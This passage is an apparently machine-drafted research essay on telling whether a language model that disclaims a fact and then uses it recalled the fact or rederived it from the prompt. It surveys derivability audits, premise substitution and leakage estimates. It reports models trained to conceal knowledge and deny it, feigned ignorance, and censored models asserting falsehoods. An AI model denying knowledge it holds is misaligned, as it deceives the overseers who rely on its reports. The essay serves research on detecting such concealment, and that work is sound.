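# Ruling out in-context rederivation when a language model uses a fact it disclaimed

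## The inference from use to knowledge, and its rival explanations

A language model will sometimes reply that it does not know a fact and then solve a problem whose solution depends on that fact. Researchers who study honesty in language models care about this pattern because it can mean that the model had the fact all along. But the problem may also have contained enough information for the model to work the fact out, and the transcript can look exactly the same in both cases.

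An examiner asks a model directly for a fact, and the model gives a *disclaimer*, a statement that it does not know the fact or is unsure of it. The examiner then sets a *dependent task*, a task that can't be answered correctly without that fact. If the model answers correctly, the examiner would like to conclude that it already had the fact when it gave the disclaimer.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, produced this behaviour on purpose. They trained a model to give advice that fits a user of one gender and to deny, when asked, that it knows the user's gender. They then asked it questions with two possible answers, where the right answer depends on the user's gender and the wording gives no hint of it. The trained model did far better than the original, which scored at or near chance. The experimenters knew the trained model had the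 fact because they had put it there, but an examiner who sees the same pattern in an ordinary model has to infer that knowledge from the model's answers.

### Weights, prompts and written reasoning

A model draws on two sources of information. One is its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the words "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana". "Louisiana" doesn't appear in the input, so it must come from the weights. *Recall* means producing a fact from what training stored in the weights. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this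 store "parametric memory", since "parameters" is another word for weights.

The other source is the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including the question, any instructions or documents, and earlier turns of the conversation. *In-context rederivation* means inferring the disclaimed fact from premises in the prompt that settle it, instead of recalling it. The two sources overlap somewhat, because the model's ability to add, subtract and read English is also in its weights, but the distinction depends on where the particular fact came from.

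A language model's answer does not show where its content came from. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes this as a general failing of language models, whose surface behaviour does not distinguish retrieval from inference, or a fact the user supplied five turns ago from one learned in training.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one, so the model can derive a fact in writing. But a long chain of thought doesn't prove that the model derived the fact, because written reasoning also helps with recall. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that it lets models answer simple factual questions they otherwise could not, even though these questions involve no steps to reason through. The paper attributes this partly to the extra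 computation that comes with producing more text, whatever the text says, and partly to related facts that prime the right one. A model can also make an inference internally without writing any of it down, so an answer given without written reasoning doesn't prove recall.

### The Harrow Bridge

In an invented example, the Harrow Bridge opened in 1937. An examiner asks a model for the year, and the model says it does not know. The examiner then asks how old the bridge was in 2000, given that it opened four years after the mayor was elected in 1933. The model answers 63.

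A model that recalls the year subtracts 1937 from 2000 and gets 63. A model that has never encountered the bridge adds 4 to 1933, subtracts the result from 2000, and also gets 63. In terms of probability:

P(recall | 63) / P(derivation | 63) = [P(recall) / P(derivation)] × [P(63 | recall) / P(63 | derivation)]

The last ratio compares how probable the answer is under each explanation. The answer is almost certain under both, so the ratio is close to 1 and the task barely changes the examiner's odds. Repeating the task a hundred times does not help. Making the final calculation harder does not help either, because the model has to do that calculation under both explanations. The examiner needs a task on which the two explanations predict different answers or success rates.

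The correct answer is good evidence against a blind guess, because a solver that had neither the year nor the premises and picked an age between 1 and 100 at random would get 63 one time in a hundred. But it is no evidence about whether the model recalled the year or derived it from the premises.

### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from the correct answer to the conclusion that the model had the fact needs five premises:

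1. The model's answer to the dependent task is correct.
2. A solver that does not use the fact will seldom get the task right.
3. A model that uses a fact must represent it internally while it computes the answer.
4. The fact entered that computation from the weights and not from the prompt.
5. If the weights could supply the fact during the task, they could also have supplied it when the examiner asked the direct question.

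The first can be checked by marking the answer. The second is less certain than it looks, because a task that seems to require a fact may only require something equivalent to it. Even in the bridge example, a solver can subtract 1933 from 2000 to get 67, then subtract 4 to get 63, without ever working out the year 1937.

The premise about internal representation has good support. Cywiński and colleagues rely on it when they search a model's internal activity for its secret, reasoning that a model must represent knowledge to act on it. Herrmann and Levinstein make use one of four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief, alongside accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) draws on their work to argue that a single verbal report is not enough evidence to attribute a belief. All three papers favour looking at what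 a model does with a fact over what it says about it. But use is only one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, and a fact the model has just computed from the prompt can meet it as well as a stored one.

If the model rederived the fact from context, the premise about where the fact came from is false, but the earlier premises can still be true. In the bridge case, the answer is right, and a model that derives the year may well represent 1937 before reaching 63. More evidence that the model used the year therefore cannot repair the argument. If an examiner detected "1937" in the model's internal activity during the task, this would confirm that the model represented the year, but not show whether the year came from training or from the sentence about the mayor.

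Researchers who measure belief through use have had to guard against this. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents asserting false facts, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, and then set tasks to which the falsehood was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven. A second model graded the results. It was instructed to give credit only for specific knowledge beyond what a reader could infer from the task's framing, and to consider whether a writer who knew nothing about the subject could have produced the same response. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on the grader's judgement of what a reader could infer.

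There is a different reason to doubt the last premise, that a model can supply in one conversation what it can supply in another. The model's beliefs may change between the two. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) observe in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that many experiments establish what a model believes in one setting and assume it believes the same in a similar one. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard under normal circumstances to get Gemini to drop the claim. They interpret this as the prompt changing the model's belief, which would make the false statement honest in its context. There is also evidence that beliefs are stable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts.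 This worked well for highly capable models, and generally worked better as capability increased. Stable belief therefore seems a reasonable default for strong models, but it is a tendency across many prompts, and an examiner usually has only one fact and one disclaimer.

### Five explanations of a correct answer

At least five explanations can account for the 63, and they differ in what they imply about the disclaimer.

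| Explanation | How the model reaches 63 | What this implies about the disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The weights supply 1937 | False, if the direct question could also have drawn out the year |
| Derivation from the prompt | 1933 plus 4 gives 1937 | True when the model gave it |
| Lucky or plausible guess | The model picks a likely age for a bridge | True |
| Derivation from other stored facts | The weights supply facts that together imply 1937 | Arguable |
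| Recall that the direct question failed to trigger | The task's wording brings up a year that the question did not | Mistaken, but possibly sincere |

Guessing matters more than the bridge example suggests, because many dependent tasks have few possible answers. The *guessing baseline* is how often a solver gives the right answer from general plausibility alone. Suppose the task had asked whether the Harrow Bridge was more than fifty years old in 2000. A solver that knew nothing about this bridge but thought most named bridges were old would say yes and be right. For a question with two options, the baseline is 50% only if both are equally plausible. Slocum and colleagues ran into this problem with events that happened after the model's training data ended. They had chosen surprising events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false versions, in which the events did not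 happen, seemed more likely. The model's answers often agreed with the false versions before it had been taught them.

The baseline also changes how to read a success rate. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models true-or-false problems with "Unknown" as an extra option. When they repeated the problems that the models had answered with "Unknown", this time without that option, the models got about 66% right. If the models solved a share *s* of these problems and guessed at random on the rest, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.66, which makes *s* about 0.32. On that assumption, the models could solve about a third of the problems they had declined to answer, rather than two thirds. These were logic problems whose premises were in the prompt, so the result carries over to stored facts only by analogy, but the correction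 for guessing applies to both.

Philosophers have long agreed that a lucky guess is not knowledge, but they disagree about why. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) describe two of the explanations, one that a guess is not a belief and another that it lacks justification. They also point out that much research on language models counts a model as knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly, as in "The capital of Germany is ___". This inference from a correct answer to knowledge is the step in dispute here.

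Derivation from other stored facts is the hardest of the five to classify. Suppose the model's training data never gave the bridge's opening year but did include a report of its fiftieth anniversary in 1987. The model can then derive 1937 without help from the prompt. Whether it "had" the year depends on the standard. Under one definition that Fierro and colleagues formalise, a model fully believes something only if it also believes everything that follows from it. By that standard, a model that disclaims 1937 does not fully believe the anniversary report either. Hardly any person would pass such a test, and the same paper describes a looser version that covers only relevant consequences and holds only probably. In practice, an examiner needs to determine whether the model could have answered the direct question with a little thought. If it could, its disclaimer was at least careless, though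 not necessarily a lie. Removing the premises from the task will not distinguish this case from simple recall, because in both the information comes from the weights.

Finally, a direct question can fail to retrieve a fact that the weights hold. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that failed recall limits the factual accuracy of leading models more than missing facts do, and that these failures are concentrated in rare facts and questions that reverse the usual order. A question that names a mayor might retrieve a fact that one naming a bridge did not. A fact may also be present too weakly for a model to produce it unaided. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that small models could produce almost none of the right answers in some categories, yet still chose the right answer over a random wrong one at least half the time.

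### Four kinds of disclaimer

How much a correct answer reveals depends on what the model said beforehand. A model *denies* a fact when it says it does not know it, as the gender model of Cywiński and colleagues does in replying "I have no information about your gender". A denial is a claim about the model itself that can be true or false, and it conflicts with later recall more sharply than any other disclaimer does. *Refusal Steering* (2025) lists "feigned ignorance" among the ways models avoid a topic, and gives the example of a model that claims to be drawing a blank on what evolution is.

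Denying knowledge of a subject is different from making a false statement about it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models trained to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, these models often refuse, change the subject or assert falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge. This inference is easier than one from a dependent task, because the correct answers contain details that the question did not supply, such as the image of "Tank Man", which makes rederivation an unlikely explanation.

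A model may *abstain*, or decline to answer, for reasons other than missing knowledge. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, study three causes of abstention: an unclear question (such as when *Casino Royale* came out, since more than one film has that title), a gap in the model's knowledge, and a conflict with human values (such as a request for help picking a lock). They found a pattern of internal activity for each cause in Qwen3-4B. Strengthening or weakening one pattern also changed how often the model abstained for the other two causes, which suggests that the three patterns share a component. An examiner should therefore be cautious about inferring the cause of a refusal from the refusal itself.

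Training can also teach a model to abstain on a whole type of question. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer or abstain, with another model judging their answers. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with that judge then refused 98% of new questions of that type. These refusals did not depend on whether the model had stored the particular capital. In the experiments of Ling and colleagues, models abstained almost as readily when the extra option was a random word such as "Cerulean" as when it was "Unknown". When asked to explain their abstentions, the models cited a problem with the question in 94.6% to 100% of cases, including for questions they could answer once the extra option was removed. A model's explanation for not answering is thus weak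 evidence too. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 59% of 44 "I don't know" replies cited time or effort, and only 23% cited the problem being too hard.

A model *hedges* when it gives all or part of an answer but expresses doubt, for example by saying that the bridge may date from the 1930s but that it is not sure. If it later uses 1937 correctly, it has not contradicted itself. Published figures often mix hedges with stronger disclaimers. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer, groups "I don't know", "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty together in its grading instructions. That is reasonable for its purpose, but such an abstention rate is a poor measure of how often a model denied having a fact.

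In the fourth kind, the examiner has *told the model to act as if ignorant*, for example by answering as though it were still 2022. The model's professed ignorance then follows an instruction and is not a report about itself. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models given such instructions still benefit from what they know, even when their written reasoning contains no trace of it. This is a failure to follow the instruction rather than a lie, but it shows that a fact can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

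### What an overseer stands to get wrong

Distinguishing recall from rederivation becomes important when the overseer cannot check the answer and has to rely on the model's account of what it knows, such as whether it is aware of a flaw in a program or a way around a safeguard. Cywiński and colleagues designed their audits for this situation by having a smaller, weaker model try to find out what a more capable one is hiding. If the stronger model recalled a fact that it could have stated but had denied knowing, the overseer has reason to distrust its other denials. If it rederived the fact, its disclaimer was true at the time, and the later answer shows only that it can reason.

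An overseer who mistakes rederivation for concealment will accuse a truthful model, and a developer who then trains the behaviour away will penalise an accurate admission of ignorance. If the overseer instead assumes the model worked the fact out whenever a derivation is conceivable, they will excuse a model that conceals what it knows. Further questioning may not show which happened. Smith and colleagues note that interrogation is often enough to establish what a model believes but may well fail when the model is sustaining a lie, which is the case an overseer most needs to detect.

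Researchers can separate recall from derivation in several ways. They can check whether a solver that lacks the fact can work it out from the prompt, change the premises so that memory and derivation lead to different answers, or remove the premises needed to derive the fact. They can also require an answer with no written reasoning, compare the model with one that lacks the fact, and use events from before and after the model's training cutoff.

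## Auditing the prompt: could a solver without the fact work it out?

A *derivability audit* checks whether a solver who lacks the disclaimed fact could work it out from the prompt. If so, as in the Harrow Bridge example, a correct answer is weak evidence of recall. An examiner can run the audit before asking the model anything, because it examines the task rather than the model. But the result depends on which solver the examiner has in mind.

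Suppose the examiner rewrites the bridge task so that the only number in it is 2000. The prompt now states that the Harrow Bridge opened in the same year as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model has to give the Harrow Bridge's age in 2000. A solver that has never heard of the Harrow Bridge can work out the answer, 63, only if it knows that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. Whether a fact is *derivable* from a prompt therefore depends on the solver's background knowledge and how much effort it can make.

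Researchers in database security noticed decades ago that the effort an inference takes matters. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, describes a measure that Denning and Morgenstern proposed for how much one item of data reveals about another. It runs from 0, when the first item reveals nothing about the second, to 1, when the second follows from the first. Denning and Morgenstern pointed out that the measure has a serious drawback because it does not account for the computation the inference requires. An encrypted message nearly always determines the original text, since an attacker could try every key, but trying them all is hardly practical.

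Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the observer's limits into the definition of information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the formula:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

In an audit, X is the prompt, Y is the disclaimed fact, and V is the set of prediction methods open to a solver without the fact. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that the best of these methods leaves without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains when the method can see X. Encrypting a text lowers its usable information, and decrypting the text raises it again, although in Shannon's theory no processing can add information. The same prompt may contain nothing usable for a reader with one minute and a good deal for a model that can write pages of reasoning.

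### Derivability as logic

The strictest version of the idea comes from logic. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used it in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* to study unlearning, the removal of a fact from a trained model. In their example, about an invented family, a model forgets that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross but retains that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who extracts the two retained facts can deduce the forgotten one.

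A set of facts is deductively closed under a set of rules if applying the rules to it yields nothing new. The *deductive closure* of a set K under rules R, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest deductively closed set that contains K. For an audit, K consists of the premises in the prompt, P, and the solver's background knowledge, B, without the disclaimed fact itself. The fact *f* is derivable if

f ∈ Ω(P ∪ B, R)

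In the original bridge task, P contains the mayor's election in 1933 and the four-year gap, and R includes addition, so the closure contains 1937. In the Golden Gate version, the closure contains 1937 only if B contains the Golden Gate date.

Wu and colleagues wrote 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They trained four models on these facts and then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. A method fully succeeded if the target was neither among the facts the model retained nor deducible from them. The researchers scored each method on the share it removed of a minimal set of facts whose removal blocks every derivation of the target, and on the share of other facts that survived. No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any model. The best method could remove the target alone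 with little damage, but when it also removed most of a blocking set, the model lost more than a fifth of the other facts.

The models were small and are now old, but the number of derivations depends on the facts and rules, not the models. Blocking every derivation of a single fact could require removing more than ten facts. For over half the facts, the researchers found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets to remove. An examiner who finds one derivation in a task and removes it may therefore leave several others.

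Adding facts or rules can enlarge a closure but never shrink it. If one solver can derive a fact, so can any solver that has the same facts and rules plus others, provided it makes the effort. But one solver's failure doesn't show that a solver with more facts would also fail, because the first may have lacked only a single fact.

### Derivability as a success rate

Many prompts that give a fact away do not strictly entail it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country Ali lives in, paired with a text that says Ali lives in Paris. Ali might live in Paris, Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, France becomes almost certain, because no train runs there from Texas.

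Ashby and colleagues report a classification of such leaks, or "inference channels", that allows for this. A deductive channel requires a formal proof of the secret from the visible data. An abductive channel exists if someone could complete the proof by assuming further premises. A probabilistic channel exists if the chance of an unauthorised inference exceeds an acceptable limit.

In a probabilistic audit, the examiner measures how often a solver that lacks the fact recovers it from the prompt. This rate still depends on the solver's knowledge and effort, but the examiner can estimate it by experiment without first listing every rule the solver might use.

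### Running an audit

The auditor first lists the premises in everything the model will read, including instructions, attached documents and earlier turns as well as the question, and then adds common knowledge. Database researchers often left out common knowledge. Denning and many others adopted a "closed-world assumption", under which users infer things only from what the database contains. Ashby and colleagues object that a real adversary will also use specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. *Cover Story Management* (2014) acknowledges that its own definition of a secure database covers inferences from the database's stated constraints but not deductions from outside knowledge.

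The auditor then searches for chains of inference that end in the fact. The auditor can work forward from the premises, collecting whatever follows from them, or backward from the fact, collecting whatever would imply it. Working backward usually takes less work when only one fact matters. To reach 1937, the auditor looks for anything in the prompt that ties the bridge's opening to another event, and then for anything that dates that event. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues also works backward, finding the combinations of facts that imply the target and then repeating the search on facts drawn from those combinations.

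Indirect cues are easier to miss because they don't look like premises. If the prompt includes the facts that a ferry still carried all the traffic in 1935 and that the first bus crossed the bridge in 1938, the bridge must have opened in one of four years. This doesn't imply 1937, but it gives a guesser one chance in four instead of one in a hundred. If the prompt identifies Harrow as a 1930s bridge and lists the ages 12, 35, 63 and 140 as options, only 63 fits. Formatting can also help, since an answer blank two digits wide rules out any age of 100 or more.

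Missing information can also be a cue. In an example from *Cover Story Management*, users without clearance can see that Dupont is an employee and that every employee has a salary. They find no salary listed for Dupont, so they learn that one exists and is secret.

The fact that a question is being asked can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 forecasting question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the year is 2025 and the question has been settled can deduce that the answer is no, because the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that timing revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another. In a third dataset, generated from news reports, even weak classifiers answered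 over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. News reports mostly cover things that happened, and this bias carries over into the questions. An examiner who writes tasks around facts already known to be true could introduce a similar bias.

After this inspection, the auditor gives the task to solvers that lack the fact, who should have the same time, number of attempts and room for written reasoning as the tested model. The auditor then corrects the solvers' score for guessing, as for the true-or-false problems of Ling and colleagues. If solvers who guess at random when stuck get 70% of a set of yes-or-no tasks right, they worked out 40% of the answers.

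### Provers, people and models as solvers

A formal prover, a program that applies stated rules to stated facts, gives the most trustworthy positive result because it returns a proof that anyone can check. For a fixed list of people and family relationships, it can also derive everything that follows and confirm that a fact is not included. But someone has to translate the prompt into logic first, and the translation may lose the indirect cues. Ashby and colleagues list seven ways people infer hidden information, and deduction is only one of them. The others include analogy, rules of thumb and statistics.

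Human readers can use all of these, and if the fact is obscure or invented, the examiner can be fairly confident that they don't already know it. But they are slow, and few people will put as much effort into a puzzle as a model can. Their failure is weak evidence that a solver with more knowledge or patience would fail too.

Other models are faster and closer to the tested model in ability, so they are probably the best solvers for most audits. But they may also have the fact, and a solver that recalls 1937 will make an underivable task look derivable. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes how models asked to judge whether a text contains enough information to answer a question may call an insufficient text sufficient because they fill the gaps from memory. The paper therefore filters out questions that models can answer without any text. This filter misses facts that a model has stored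 but doesn't give when asked directly. If an examiner suspects that the tested model has stored a fact it disclaimed, the solver may have stored the same fact and also fail the direct question. Experimenters who planted the fact themselves can avoid this problem by using the original model as the solver.

Joren and colleagues tested automatic judges of sufficiency on 115 difficult cases that people had labelled. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with the labels 93% of the time. A model trained to check whether a text entails a known answer was right in 94% of the cases it called sufficient, but it found only 73% of the sufficient ones, as one would expect from its stricter test.

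The same researchers also found that the leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions whose context Gemini had judged insufficient. They believe that knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. They also identified other causes, including yes-or-no questions, questions with few possible answers, texts that supplied part of a chain and left the model to infer the rest, and mistakes by the judge. Treating all these answers as proof of recall would therefore sometimes be wrong.

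### Auditing the model's stated reasons

An auditor can also examine the claims in a model's written reasoning one at a time. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, do this for backtests, in which a model has to forecast, as of some past date, an event whose outcome is already known. They split the model's rationale into single claims and give each claim a date:

τ(c) = inf { t : c ∈ K(t) or c is derivable from K(t) }

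K(t) is everything publicly known at time *t*. The temporal grounding function, τ, returns the earliest date at which someone could have known the claim or worked it out from K(t). A claim counts as leaked if that date is later than the date of the forecast. If τ ignored what could be worked out, a forecaster's sound inference would count as a leak whenever nobody had yet published the conclusion.

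Some leaked claims hardly affect the forecast, so Zhang and colleagues weight each claim by its Shapley value, a device from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. They rerun the model with different subsets of the claims. A claim's Shapley value φ is the average amount by which adding it raises the prediction score, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is the leaked share of the total weight:

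leakage rate = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim *i* is leaked and 0 if it is not.

Suppose a rationale claims that the town elected its mayor in 1933 and that the bridge opened four years later, and that the model gets the bridge's age right only when it has both claims. Each claim then has a Shapley value of 1/2, while a claim that the bridge is green has a value of 0. If the rationale also states that the bridge opened in 1937, and that claim is enough by itself, its value is 2/3 and the two premises fall to 1/6 each. These values would be the same whether the model had recalled 1937 or had added 4 to 1933, because Shapley values measure how much each statement affects the answer, not where the model got the statement.

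Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 1,942 questions settled before the models' training cutoffs and on 827 settled afterwards, whose outcomes the models could not have memorised. They prompted the models to use only information from before the forecast date.

| Model | Leakage where memorising was possible | Leakage where it was impossible | Leakage where it was impossible, with date-filtered search |
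|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% | 0.6% | 16.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 18.5% |

The near-zero rates in the middle column suggest that the method raises few false alarms. The two groups of questions came from different collections, so something other than memory may explain part of the gap between the first two columns. The last column shows how much information from after the search engine's date limit still reaches a model through search results. An auditor should therefore count search results as part of the prompt.

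Two further tests with Qwen3.5-35B show why derivability matters. In one, the model ranked stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, which depended largely on a pandemic that nobody could have foreseen. When a second pass removed the claims it judged to be leaked, performance on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.704 to 0.602. In the other, the model predicted US Supreme Court decisions, for which precedents and legal texts were available beforehand. The same step lowered performance only from 0.815 to 0.813, so the leaked knowledge added almost nothing where a solver could reach the answer from legitimate evidence.

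The pipeline falls short of the definition it implements because it dates most claims by their sources and does not search for derivations. A claim that a shrewd forecaster could have inferred in August, but that newspapers first printed in September, will probably count as leaked. Dating by source works well when the claim reports an event. When asked as of 1 September 2018 whether Elon Musk would face sanctions over a tweet about buying out Tesla, Qwen cited a settlement and dated it to late August. The check moved the date to 29 September and found that leaked claims carried 46% of the weight. But the method covers only the reasons the model writes down, so a low leakage rate does not rule out recall that those reasons don't reveal.

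### From success rates to an estimate of recall

If an audit shows that a task is partly derivable, the examiner can still ask whether the tested model does better than derivation would explain. Suppose that solvers without the fact get 70% of a set of dependent tasks right and the tested model gets 90%. Let *r* be the share of tasks on which the tested model recalls the fact. Assume that recall always produces the right answer, that the tested model derives as well as the solvers do, and that recall and derivation are independent. Then

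r + (1 − r) × 0.7 = 0.9

and *r* = 0.2 / 0.3 = 2/3. The 70% already includes lucky guesses, so the examiner should not subtract the guessing baseline again.

Much of this result depends on assuming that recall and derivation are independent. If the tested model can derive the answer on 70% of the tasks, the scores show only that it needed recall on another 20%. It might have recalled the fact on none of the derivable tasks or on all of them, so without independence *r* could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The assumption may not hold, because a famous bridge is both easier to recall and easier to date from other things the model knows.

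The assumption about ability is more fragile still. If the tested model derives the answer at a rate *d*, then

r = (0.9 − d) / (1 − d)

This gives 1/2 when *d* is 0.8, 1/3 when *d* is 0.85, and 0 when *d* is 0.9. A model that derives better than the solvers could therefore score 90% without recalling anything. Running more tasks does not help, because the estimate still assumes that the tested model has the same *d* as the solvers. Under that assumption, sampling error alone leaves *r* between roughly 0.45 and 0.89 with 100 tasks for each party, and between 0.64 and 0.69 with 10,000.

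Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, proved a similar result for forecasting. Scores alone are consistent with any amount of leakage in a range that starts at zero, and more data does not narrow the range. An outside reference can narrow it, such as a control model that has not seen the answers but otherwise responds to the questions as the tested model does. When they used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a deliberately weak control, their leakage estimate for a Qwen model rose to 0.055 on their accuracy scale. With GPT-5, a closer match, they found no significant leakage. An examiner who relies on a weak solver risks the same error, because the tested model's better reasoning will look like recall.

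Before seeing the results, Zhang and Stadie chose GPT-5 as their control by comparing candidates with the Qwen model on questions chosen to be free of leakage. An examiner could likewise give the solver and the tested model similar tasks about bridges that don't exist. Neither can recall anything about those bridges, so their scores reflect only derivation and guessing. If both get 70%, the estimate of 2/3 becomes more credible. If the tested model gets 85%, the estimate falls to 1/3. The match may still be imperfect, since GPT-5 later failed a separate test of whether its scores followed the same trend over time as Qwen's.

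### When the search finds nothing

If an auditor finds a derivation, any solver able to follow it could work out the fact, but a derivation may exist even if the auditor finds none. Ashby and colleagues cite an observation by Goguen and Meseguer that, for most interesting systems of inference, deciding whether a conclusion follows is at best "semidecidable": a program can confirm in finite time that a conclusion follows, but may run forever if it does not. In *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties*, Thuraisingham recalls showing in 1990 that the general inference problem in databases is unsolvable. Thuraisingham also notes that a database owner can run a data-mining tool to see what can be deduced with it, but an adversary may have other tools.

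Database researchers' detection programs had the same problem. Merlin looked for indirect paths between items the database was supposed to keep separate, but its developers recognised that it missed genuine inferences. DISSECT covered only certain types of deduction. According to *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, existing detectors concentrated on a database's schema (the plan of its tables and columns), although the data can allow further inferences. Ashby and colleagues conclude that no general solution is possible and that no single tool handles every kind of inference.

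These researchers mostly worried about human users. A language model, however, may know more and reason better than any available auditor, so it can find derivations that every auditor has missed. The overseer would then mistake derivation for recall. This risk is greatest when a weaker model audits a stronger one, as in the audits of Cywiński and colleagues.

Repeated failure puts an upper bound on the success rate of the solver tested, but not of other solvers. If none of 60 independent attempts recovers the fact, the examiner can be about 95% confident that this solver's success rate is below 5%. Zhang and Stadie make the general point, in discussing their own negative results, that a null result provides a bound but not certification.

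An auditor can get a stronger negative result by describing two situations that fit the prompt and the background knowledge but differ on the fact. If the only information in the prompt is that the bridge opened some years after 1933, both 1937 and 1941 fit, and even the most capable solver can't validly deduce which is right. Ashby and colleagues report a related argument by Marks that if a database's visible data does not imply its hidden data within the database itself, no chain of reasoning can connect them, even one that uses outside knowledge.

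For a prompt, however, such a proof rules out only strict deduction from the background knowledge the auditor listed. A solver may still judge 1937 more likely than 1941, and if it also knows that the builder went bankrupt in 1938, it can rule out 1941.

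## Changing the premises so that memory and derivation give different answers

An examiner who knows how a model could derive a disclaimed fact can use *counterfactual substitution*, which means changing a premise in the prompt so that the derivation leads to a new answer while memory still supplies the old one. Researchers can also change the stored fact by further training, but that requires access to the model's weights.

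In the original Harrow Bridge task, recall and derivation both give 63. If the examiner moves the mayor's election from 1933 to 1931 and changes nothing else, a model that follows the premises adds 4 to 1931, gets 1935, and answers 65. A model that recalls 1937 can still answer 63, which no longer follows from the prompt. Other responses are possible.

| Response | What it supports |
|---|---|
| 63, the recalled value | Recall, unless a guess or a slip could also produce 63 |
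| 65, the derived value | The model followed the premises, whether or not it has the year stored |
| Another age, such as 69 | A slip (69 comes from forgetting the four years), a guess, or confusion |
| A refusal | Very little, since the model may have noticed a conflict or may simply distrust the question |
| A remark that the bridge opened in 1937 | Recall, whichever age the model then gives |
| A remark that the dates look wrong, with no year | Weak evidence of recall |

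The exception in the first row matters when choosing the new date. If the examiner had moved the election to 1941, the derived age would be 55. But a model that subtracted 1941 from 2000 and then mistakenly added the four years instead of subtracting them would get 63, and would appear to have recalled the year. The examiner can avoid this by first working out the likely mistakes and then choosing a date for which none of them gives 63.

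### Where the method comes from

Researchers developed substitution to measure how often question-answering systems ignore the documents they receive. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name, date or number of the same type. In one passage about the First World War, they replaced Germany with Taiwan as the country the United States declared war on, but the system still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought.

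They sorted the answers into original, substitute and other, and counted only questions that the system had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. Their memorization ratio is

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

where p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substitutes. They tested versions of T5, an early Google language model, after training them on sets of questions. On questions from that training or similar to it, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

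Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the "other" answers and found that nearly half were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, when a passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", the system answered "the oiled bird" (the name means "the crazy chicken"). A few were the original answer in slightly different words, which an examiner should count as recall. The inventions show that a conflicting passage can make a model invent an answer to a question it answered correctly before, so an unexpected third answer is not evidence that the model lacks the fact.

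A low ratio can mean that the model followed the prompt over a stored answer, or that it had no stored answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the lowest ratios include questions whose answers the model may never have known, and that the ratio doesn't distinguish between the two cases. This was less of a problem for the ratio's inventors, who had trained the systems on many of the questions. It matters more for disclaimed facts, because nobody knows whether the model has a stored answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, small models almost never gave the memorised author of a book when the prompt named a different one. Several of them couldn't name a single author in the test even without the false statement, so their results aren't evidence that they deferred to the prompt.

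### MemoReason

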